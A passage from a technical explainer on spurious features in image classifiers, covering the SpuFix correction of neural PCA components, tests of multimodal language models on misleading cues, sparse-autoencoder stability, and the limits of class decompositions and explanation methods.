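ψ̄ is the class average in the new network. Suppose a feeder adds 3 to one weighted activation and 1 to another. If half of the images contain a feeder, the two activations deviate from their averages by (1.5, 0.5) in images with a feeder and (−1.5, −0.5) in images without one. The original α is +2 for images with a feeder and −2 for the others, so b points along (3, 1), or about (0.95, 0.32) once scaled. The images with a feeder lie about 1.58 from the average in that direction, and the entries of b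 add up to about 1.26. SpuFix subtracts the product of these two numbers, 2, from the logits of the images with a feeder.

If a class has several spurious components, the matching directions may not be orthogonal, so subtracting each one separately could remove the same evidence twice. SpuFix avoids this by using least squares to fit ψ̃(x) − ψ̄ with all the directions at once. On the original network, this procedure gives the same result as the original correction. SpuFix requires no retraining and no new labels.

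### How much SpuFix helps

SpuFix raised the robust ResNet50's mAUC from 0.630 to 0.763. The score improved for 95 of the 100 classes, and for 49 of them by at least 0.1. "Bookshop", whose spurious feature is a storefront, rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of this loss as an improvement, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often not visible in the cropped test image, so the network could get the label right only by using spurious features.

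Most other networks improved much less:

- ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet-1k, rose from 0.803 to 0.819.
- VOLO-D5 rose from 0.882 to 0.907.
- The ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k rose from 0.917 to 0.925.

Their accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points. Imperfect matching between networks may limit the gains, but it can't be the only reason, because the transferred correction raised the mAUC of Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet50 from 0.651 to 0.764, almost as much as on the original network. The ordinary networks started from higher scores, and they may also spread the evidence for a spurious feature over directions that a single b does not capture.

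These tests are somewhat circular, because both SpuFix and the selection of images use α. As a check, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings along canals, and US flags, without using α or any classifier's predictions. The table shows how the robust ResNet50 labelled them.

| Photographs | Wrong label | Errors before | Errors after | Mean probability before | Mean probability after |
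|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeders | "Hummingbird" | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Canals with buildings | "Gondola" | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| US flags | "Flagpole" | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

SpuFix reduced the errors from 21 to 7. The figures from before the fix also give a rough estimate of how often a spurious feature alone triggers the wrong label when nobody has selected the images for errors, but thirty photographs from three classes are a small sample, and the network is unusually inaccurate.

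### When the object is in the picture

Spurious ImageNet doesn't show how much the surroundings matter when the class object is present. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) studied this by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and filling the holes with an image generator. They then pasted each object, at different sizes, onto either its own background or one from another photograph.

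A standard ResNet-50 was 65.9% accurate on original backgrounds and 46.6% on random ones when the object was centred and covered a quarter of the image. When the object covered only a sixteenth, accuracy fell to 38.6% and 8.7%. Backgrounds from ten classes with especially strong spurious features, such as "gondola" and "volleyball", lowered accuracy even more. The artificial look of the pasted images probably explains why accuracy was well below the usual 76.1% even for large objects on their own backgrounds. It doesn't explain the gap between original and random backgrounds, although some of that gap may arise because the pasted rectangles blend in better with their own surroundings.

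### Tests on multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, tested whether such models also rely on spurious features. Their method does not decompose activations. For each object, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear near the object, and filters remove unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself.
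2. An object detector scores every image for each remaining cue.
3. For each cue, the researchers take the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images and ask the model in three different wordings whether the object is present.
4. They keep the cue with the largest difference in "yes" answers between the two groups.

One run of the test used ImageNet images that contain the object, and the other used ImageNet images that do not. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the 100 ImageNet classes used in Spurious ImageNet.

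| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Qwen3.5 gave false "yes" answers about 10 times as often with the cue as without it, and the other models did so 18 to 26 times as often. On everyday scenes from the COCO collection, a feeder was LLaVA's strongest cue for "bird".

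Step 4 exaggerates the differences, because even if no cue had any effect, the largest of many random differences would usually be above zero. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and report that the cues they found are statistically significant, but the figures are still closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical cue. They also warn against using the figures to rank the models. All five models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B, dates from 2026 and showed the same effect. It gave the most false "yes" answers with the cue on the ImageNet classes, but its differences on COCO were the smallest of the five.

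Hosseini and colleagues also tested three of the models on Spurious ImageNet itself. On images with the spurious feature but no class object, Qwen2-VL wrongly answered "yes" 9.5% of the time, Llama-3.2 11.0% and LLaVA 12.5%. Without the feature, the rates were 1.2% to 2.2%. Even with the feature, the error rates were much lower than the 71% or more that ConvNeXt-L had on "quill" and "puck", but those are only two of the 100 classes, and the tasks differ. A classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels even if none fits, while a language model can answer "no". The language models also weren't used to select the images, so the selection rule didn't directly inflate their error rates.

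Changing the question had mixed effects. Telling the models to watch out for misleading backgrounds raised all three models' error rates on images with the spurious feature, with LLaVA's rising from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking for a description of the image first lowered the rate to between 4.0% and 7.6%. But on a separate set of images showing the object without its usual surroundings, asking for a description first made LLaVA recognise the object less often (72.0% instead of 85.2%).

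### The same features in a vision transformer

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, looked for spurious features in the connections inside a network. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations of one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder uses a small number of active units to predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. The transcoder's weights therefore show how strongly a unit in an early layer can affect a unit in a later one.

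For each class, the researchers picked the unit with the most influence on the class logit. They then looked for earlier units that were strongly connected to it but rarely active with it on images of the class. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, they found a bird-feeder unit for "hummingbird" and a graffiti unit for "freight car".

These match two of the features that NPCA found, even though the method and network are different. But Chen and colleagues present them only as examples, without numbers, and did not test the network on feeders or graffiti alone. They also note that units which are rarely active together can have large connection weights just through interference, and their criterion would not distinguish such pairs from spurious features. It would also miss a spurious feature that appears in most of the class's images.

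Their numerical test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most birds appear on the matching background. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of a CLIP network and compared the units it used for birds on land with those it used for birds on water. They then replaced the activation of each unit that appeared in only one of the two sets with its average. This raised accuracy on water-birds on land from 48% to 71% and lowered accuracy on land-birds on land from 98% to 95%. Doing the same to random units lowered accuracy on water-birds on land to 22%.

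The choice of units clearly matters, but the researchers had to sort the images by background for this test, so they already knew the subgroups. They also report results for only these two groups. A correction that made the classifier predict "water-bird" more often would also raise accuracy on water-birds on land. Results for land-birds on water would help rule that out.

### Suppressing parts found without subgroup labels

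Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, need only the ordinary class labels, so their method is closer to the situation with hidden subgroups. They cut patches from the images that a network assigns to a class and use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to split the patches' activations into parts. They then use the network's mistakes to decide which parts are spurious.

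For each misclassified image, they compute how the activations would have to change to reduce the error, and move them one step in that direction without changing the network's weights. Take the class "land-bird". If the network mistakes a land-bird on water for a water-bird, the step should add the part for land backgrounds. If it mistakes a water-bird on land for a land-bird, the step should remove that part. The bias score of a part is

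S = ½ (share of missed class images where the step adds the part + share of wrongly included images where it removes the part)

Changes in the opposite direction are subtracted from both shares. If the step adds the land part to a net 70% of the first group and removes it from a net 60% of the second, S is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat parts with a score above 0.55 as spurious, subtract them from the activations of new images, and rescale each result to the original activation's length. They chose the threshold on Waterbirds, where parts above it consisted mostly of background.

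The next table gives accuracy on the worst subgroup. The last column gives this accuracy when the researchers suppressed the same number of parts at random. The ranges are standard errors over ten runs.

| Dataset | Original network | Spurious parts suppressed | Random parts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5% | 63.8 ± 4.0% | 43.7 ± 8.5% |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5% | 53.8 ± 4.1% | 45.4 ± 17.9% |

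On Waterbirds, overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%, and random suppression gave no such improvement in the worst subgroup. This is good evidence that the parts affect predictions on new images. The CelebA result is weaker evidence, because the random control varied so much between runs that it could have done equally well. The CelebA parts also corresponded only loosely to gender, the known spurious attribute. One part for "blond" seemed to respond to hair length or shape.

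Suppression did not help on a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was 31.2% without suppression and between 15.0% and 30.4% with it, depending on the images used to find the parts. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape overlap in the activations, so removing one also removes some of the other. Such mixed results are common. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

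Methods that retrain the network with labels for the spurious attribute do much better, reaching 81.1% to 88.9% on CelebA's worst subgroup with the same type of network. Suppression therefore achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible with labels, but it can be used on a trained network whose spurious features are unlabelled.

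## What can a decomposition not show about the model?

SpuFix and similar corrections can only remove evidence that a decomposition has captured. A small invented class is enough to prove that class-wise neural PCA (NPCA) can miss evidence completely, even if a subgroup's whole logit depends on it.

### Evidence that cancels out

Suppose a class has three hidden subgroups of equal size, and each activates only its own neuron. The weighted activations ψ(x) are then (c, 0, 0), (0, c, 0) or (0, 0, c). With a bias of zero, every image has a logit of c, and all of it comes from one neuron. NPCA still gives every component a contribution of zero:

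1. The class average is (c/3, c/3, c/3), and its entries add up to c.
2. An image from the first subgroup deviates from this average by (2c/3, −c/3, −c/3). These entries add up to zero, and so do those of the other two subgroups.
3. All the variation therefore lies in the plane of directions whose entries add up to zero. For any component v in that plane, ⟨1, v⟩ = 0, so α is zero for every image.
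4. The remaining component is (1, 1, 1)/√3, at right angles to the plane. No image in the class deviates from the average in this direction, so α is zero here too.

Such cancellation was harmless in the earlier example of birds facing left and right. Suppose instead that the third neuron responds to feeders, and the network recognises birds at feeders by the feeder alone. An empty feeder then has ψ = (0, 0, c) and the same logit as a real hummingbird. All its α values are zero, so SpuFix would subtract nothing. The visualization would also fail, because no change to a grey image can increase an α that is zero for every image.

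Subgroups could easily end up with similar totals, because training pushes every image of a class towards a high logit, whatever evidence the logit comes from. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network, but if the entries of v add up to nearly zero, SpuFix removes very little, even though sorting by α still puts the images in a useful order.

It helps to sort the images by their projection on v instead of by α and to look at both ends. In this case, k-means with three clusters recovers the subgroups, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) with three parts recovers the three neurons, each contributing c when measured from zero.

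The example also shows why a component need not match a subgroup. The variance is c²/3 in every direction of the plane, so the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane fits equally well. Tiny differences in the sample then determine which pair PCA returns. If the first subgroup has 434 of 1,300 images and the others have 433 each, the first component separates the first subgroup from the other two. If the first has 432 and the others have 434 each, the first component separates the second subgroup from the third, and the first lies midway between them.

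Three subgroups also give only two components with any variance, because subtracting the average removes one direction. In general, k subgroups of this kind span k − 1 directions, so the number of components is not the number of subgroups.

### Rare and spread-out subgroups

PCA tends to put rare subgroups in late components, and a short calculation shows how large this disadvantage is. If a share p of the images lies at distance d from the rest along some direction, and the rest are at zero, the average is pd. The subgroup deviates from it by (1 − p)d and the other images by −pd, so the variance is

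p · (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) · p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The last column of the table gives the distance at which a subgroup adds as much variance as a 15% subgroup at distance 1.

| Share of the class | Images out of 1,300 | Variance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 650 | 0.25d² | 0.7 |
| 15% | 195 | 0.1275d² | 1.0 |
| 5% | 65 | 0.0475d² | 1.6 |
| 1% | 13 | 0.0099d² | 3.6 |

If a property affects only one neuron, d is the amount it adds to the logit. So if feeders appear in 15% of the photographs and add 4 to the logit, a property that appears in 1% of the photographs would have to add about 14 to rank equally.

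Evidence spread over many neurons also ranks lower. Suppose a property adds s to the logit equally through m neurons. Each weighted activation then rises by s/m, so images with the property are only s/√m away from those without it, and the variance is p(1 − p)s²/m. With 100 neurons, feeders in 15% of the images would produce only as much variance as an equally strong single-neuron property in fewer than two photographs.

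If PCA isolates the property in one component, α is (1 − p)s for the images that have it, however many neurons are involved. Ranking components by the variance of α instead of the eigenvalue would therefore remove the disadvantage of spread-out evidence, but it would not help find rare subgroups. Ranking components by their largest α would help find rare subgroups, but it would also bring up single odd photographs. Neither ranking helps if PCA has mixed the property with others.

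### Would another sample give the same components?

A component that represents a real subgroup should reappear in another sample of images from the same class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues tested this for ten ImageNet classes in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023). They decomposed the penultimate activations of different subsets of 1,000 images, matched the components and compared their directions. The table gives results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Lower is better in both columns.

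| Method | Reconstruction error | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 |
| NMF | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| K-means | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |

PCA reproduced the activations best, but its components changed far more than those of the other methods. Fel and colleagues warn that this may undermine confidence in PCA's results. They tested ordinary PCA, but NPCA could have the same problem because it must also choose between directions with similar variance.

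The comparison may exaggerate PCA's disadvantage because it uses cosines, which measure angles from the origin. Suppose two cluster centres lie at (10, 3) and (10, 1). They lie in opposite directions from their midpoint, but their cosine is 0.98 because both have the same large first entry. K-means centres and NMF parts can all contain much of the class average, so they may match well between subsets even if the differences between subgroups do not. PCA subtracts the average first, so the average doesn't raise its cosines in this way. A flipped sign could also make PCA's components seem to match less well, if the comparison treats v and −v as different directions.

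Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Ablating Archetypes*. They ran k-means on the activations of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, for small patches of images. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.30, and it fell to about zero once the researchers subtracted the average activation.

An average over all components can also hide large differences in their stability. A component whose variance is far from that of any other should change little between samples. Two components with nearly the same variance can rotate freely within the plane they span, as in the three-subgroup example, while the plane itself stays the same. A fairer check on NPCA would be to split the class's images in half at random, run NPCA on each half, and compare such planes as well as single components.

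### Agreement between training runs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also learn different directions from the same data, because their training starts from random weights. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of about 0.5 for SAEs trained on DINOv2 that differed only in their random seed, where 1 means identical directions. It reports much higher stability after restricting each direction to a weighted average of fixed points, usually k-means centres.

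Brzozowski and Chung argue that the improvement comes from the starting point. With this method, every run begins with the same cluster centres as its directions, so two runs agree perfectly before training starts. They tested this on DINOv2 activations from images of a single class, rabbits, and measured the distance between two runs as

(1/m) · min Σᵢ (1 − cos(dᵢ, d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎))

Here m is the number of directions, p pairs each direction dᵢ of one run with one direction of the other, and the minimum is over all pairings. The distance was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.243 for the restricted SAEs, and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that started from the same cluster centres. The runs therefore agreed less with the restriction than with the shared start alone.

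They also trained restricted SAEs from different starting points on activations from a small language model. The runs became more similar, but more slowly than runs of ordinary SAEs. The experiments cover one image class and one language model, with one choice of settings for each, so the restriction might still help elsewhere.

PCA has no random start, so it always gives the same components for the same images, even when those directions are arbitrary. K-means and NMF also repeat their results if the random seed is fixed. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence only if the runs had different starting points or different images.

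Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define what it would mean for the data to determine the result. An SAE is nearly identifiable if any two independent trainings on unlimited data satisfy

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

D and D′ hold the directions of the two SAEs, and f(x) and f′(x) are the amounts of each direction that the SAEs assign to an input x. The matrix Π puts the units in the same order and can flip their signs. The limits ε_D and ε_z should be small.

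Stable directions provably do not guarantee that the amount of each direction assigned to an image is stable. For some sets of directions, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different units on some inputs. Suppose the directions are "bird" (1, 0), "feeder" (0, 1) and "bird at a feeder" (1, 1), and the SAE may use two of them per image. The activations (2, 1) equal two parts "bird" plus one part "feeder", or one part "bird" plus one part "bird at a feeder". Two SAEs with the same three directions could therefore differ in whether the feeder unit is active on this image.

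A second theorem gives conditions under which SAEs are nearly identifiable. The reconstruction must be accurate, units that are active together must have nearly perpendicular directions, and the units must occur in varied combinations. A single class can easily violate the last condition. For any two units, the theorem requires a possible pair of inputs, one activating the first unit and the other activating the second, that share no active units. If a "hummingbird" unit is active in every image of the class, no such pair exists within the class. The guarantee then does not apply, although the SAE may still be stable in practice.

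Nelson and colleagues also trained SAEs on DINOv2 activations for patches of ImageNet photographs. The matched directions of two standard SAEs had an average cosine of 0.836, well above the stability in *Archetypal SAE*. The training recipe may explain the difference, since Nelson and colleagues found that it strongly affects stability. But the sets of units that the two SAEs activated on the same patch had an overlap of only 0.519, which means they shared about 27 of the 40 units each activated. Training the directions to be closer to perpendicular raised the overlap to 0.585. Adding a more powerful encoder reduced it to 0.356 despite giving the lowest reconstruction error, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a decomposition is stable.

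The newest of these methods does without a learned encoder. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, find the amounts a for each input x by minimising

½ ‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ, with no aⱼ below zero

W holds the directions, b is a fixed list of numbers, and λ controls how strongly the method favours few directions. Two further steps correct the size of the amounts and discourage near-duplicate directions. In tests on two vision networks and two language models, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, and the amounts had a correlation of 0.78. These results were 1.9% better for directions and 13.3% better for amounts than the best existing SAE on each measure.

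On artificial data with known directions, methods whose runs agreed with each other tended to find the right answer (the correlation was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for amounts). But Choi and colleagues caution that agreement alone does not show that a decomposition is correct, and real activations have no known answer to check it against.

A stable decomposition also doesn't show how finely to divide a class. In a set of 3,072 directions for CLIP activations, one direction corresponded to "Golden Retriever". In a set of 12,288, six directions were similar to that one, and they corresponded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. If both sets are stable, we can't use stability to decide whether photographs of puppies are a separate subgroup.

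### One layer and one logit

NPCA uses only the penultimate activations and the class weights. Two networks with the same class weights and the same activations on the class's training images therefore have identical components, even if their earlier layers work differently. Suppose every feeder in the training images is made of red glass. One network's feeder neuron might respond to red things and another's to glass, and their activations on these images could be the same. A photograph of a clear glass feeder would distinguish the two networks, because it would activate only the neuron that responds to glass. Relevance propagation can trace a component's contribution back to earlier layers, which NPCA cannot do.

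NPCA also splits only one logit, whereas the predicted probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Adding the same list of numbers u to every class's weights changes every logit by ⟨u, φ(x)⟩, so softmax gives the same probabilities, but the components can change completely. In the two-neuron example, "hummingbird" had a weight of 2 for the bird and 1 for the feeder. Subtracting 1 from every class's feeder weight reduces the hummingbird feeder weight to 0, so its feeder component disappears. The network is still exactly as likely to label an empty feeder "hummingbird", because the feeder now lowers the logits of the other classes instead.

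Ordinary training limits this problem. With the usual cross-entropy loss and plain gradient descent, the changes to a neuron's class weights sum to zero at every step, so their average stays near its small starting value. For other networks, one could subtract the average weights of all classes from wₖ before running NPCA. The method would then decompose the difference between the class's logit and the average logit, and this difference does not depend on u.

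### Another network's embeddings

Several methods decompose embeddings from a separate network, usually CLIP, instead of the classifier's own activations. PCA on CLIP embeddings does not involve the classifier, so it gives the same components whether or not the classifier relies on feeders.

DIM and Domino also use the classifier's results, such as its losses or predictions, but they can still pick out a feature that has no effect on the classifier or miss one that does. Suppose the photographs taken at feeders are blurrier than the others, and the classifier does worse on blurry photographs. If CLIP's embeddings record feeders more clearly than blur, DIM could pick the feeder direction even though feeders have no effect on the classifier. In another case, an X-ray classifier might respond to the noise pattern of a particular scanner. If CLIP's embeddings do not record that pattern, no split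 of them can reveal it.

Sohoni and colleagues also had mixed results with BiT, another separate network, which helped to find blond men but not handwritten eights. A separate network is therefore useful for suggesting subgroups, as long as someone then checks them against the classifier. One way to check is to look for a matching direction in the classifier's weighted activations, as SpuFix does when it moves a correction to a new network. If no direction there varies with the proposed subgroup, the subgroup probably accounts for little of the logit.

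### Centroids in place of activations

Even a difference in the classifier's own activations may not affect its output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) includes this point in a lemma about ReLU networks. Two sets of images can have clearly separate activations in one layer and still get identical outputs, for example because a later layer gives the difference a weight of zero. NPCA accounts for this in the penultimate layer by using the class weights, but a decomposition of an earlier layer has no equivalent correction.

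Another claim in the lemma is that some layer must separate the two sets linearly for the network to treat them as different features. This claim is less convincing because the proof assumes that some neuron must be active for only one of the sets. But one set could activate both or neither of two neurons while the other activates exactly one of them. The sets would then produce different activation patterns, though neither neuron would separate them.

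Walker and colleagues propose decomposing "centroids" instead of activations. Close to any given image, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function plus a constant. The centroid summarises that function with one number per input, which is the input's total effect on all the outputs:

μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ 1

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Under the linear centroids hypothesis, the features a network uses correspond to directions among centroids.

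For example, suppose part of a network has two inputs, one for birds and one for feeders, and a single output:

2 · bird + ReLU(feeder − 1)

When a photograph has no feeder, small changes in the feeder input don't affect the output, so the centroid is (2, 0). A photograph with a feeder input of 4 has a different centroid, (2, 1). An input of 2 also gives (2, 1), although the output is lower. Centroids therefore show which function the network applies to an image, but not how large the output is.

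Centroids are unsuitable for NPCA's layer because the Jacobian between the penultimate layer and a class logit is just the list of class weights. Every image therefore has the same centroid, and PCA would find nothing. Centroids can only help find subgroups if they come from an earlier, non-linear part of the network. Effects can also cancel out there. An input that raises one output by 1 and lowers another by 1 has a centroid entry of zero, although it may well change the prediction.

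Walker and colleagues coloured images of clothing and varied how closely the colour followed the class label. They then trained linear classifiers to recover the colour from either the activations or the centroids. They report that centroids are less likely than activations to reveal a property that the network represents but does not use. The paper calls such a property "spurious", which is almost the opposite of a misleading feature that a classifier relies on. In a ResNet50, PCA on the centroids also separated images of two different textures. The researchers knew the groups in advance in both cases, so it remains unclear whether centroids would help find unknown subgroups within a class.

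### False alarms and missed features

A component's α measures its real contribution to the logit, but people may misname the component, and the contribution may be too small to change any prediction. A component therefore doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the property it is named after. Evidence from other kinds of explanation shows that people can easily think a classifier relies on a property when it doesn't, or miss a property it does rely on.

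For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built classifiers and knew whether each one relied on a spurious signal. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class. The tasks included estimating bone age from hand X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and "normal" if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

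They tested heat maps, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. A tester who knew what to look for could use heat maps or TCAV to confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes, but both methods worked poorly for the blur. If the tester did not know the signal and had only images without it, none of the three methods could reliably identify a network that relied on it.

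Heat maps also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag even though the normal networks ignored it. On a scale where identical maps score 1, these maps had a similarity to the ideal map for a network that used only the tag of 0.46 to 0.61 on X-rays with a tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on dog photographs. TCAV was less prone to this error.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for the spurious network.

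| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who knew about the signals and saw TCAV results rejected the network. Some of this caution was misplaced, since influence functions also lowered the median rating of the normal network from 4 to 3 among people who did not know about the signals.

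Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain the necessary information even if people do not notice it. For each artificial signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained another classifier to distinguish the two kinds using their explanations, and tested it on networks it had not seen. On simple images of shapes, its accuracy was 72% to 83% with heat maps, 80% to 89% with influence functions and 71% to 74% with concept-based explanations, compared with 50% for guessing.

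This is limited evidence about unknown signals, because Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same signal. Someone with only one network and no idea what is wrong with it could not build such a classifier. Fel also reports that heat maps could reveal biases in simpler situations but were of little use to real users in complex ones.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test decompositions of a class. A decomposition has the important advantage of using training images that contain the signal, without anyone having to name the signal beforehand. But this would not necessarily have helped in their experiment. In their example of a contaminated dataset, every X-ray of a child before puberty gets the tag, so a decomposition of that class could not find the tag because it would not vary within the class. A blur in only some of the images would vary, but it could still fail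 the labelling protocol of Neuhaus and colleagues, which requires the generated image to show an object that does not belong to the class.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the classifier has no spurious features. A spurious feature may be in every image, too rare to rank among the first 128 components, or outside the ten that the labeller sees. Its contributions may also cancel out. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that not every model picks up every spurious correlation, so finding none in their robust network does not show that a different network has none.

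Researchers could measure how much a search misses by planting features. They could add a small mark to 1%, 5% or 15% of a class's images, train a network, and confirm that it relies on the mark. A labeller who does not know about the mark would then inspect the components. Bissoto and colleagues similarly tested their clustering method with artificial marks on chest X-rays. If labellers usually found the mark at 15% but not at 1%, finding nothing in a search would be reasonable evidence against common spurious features of that kind, but not against rare ones.
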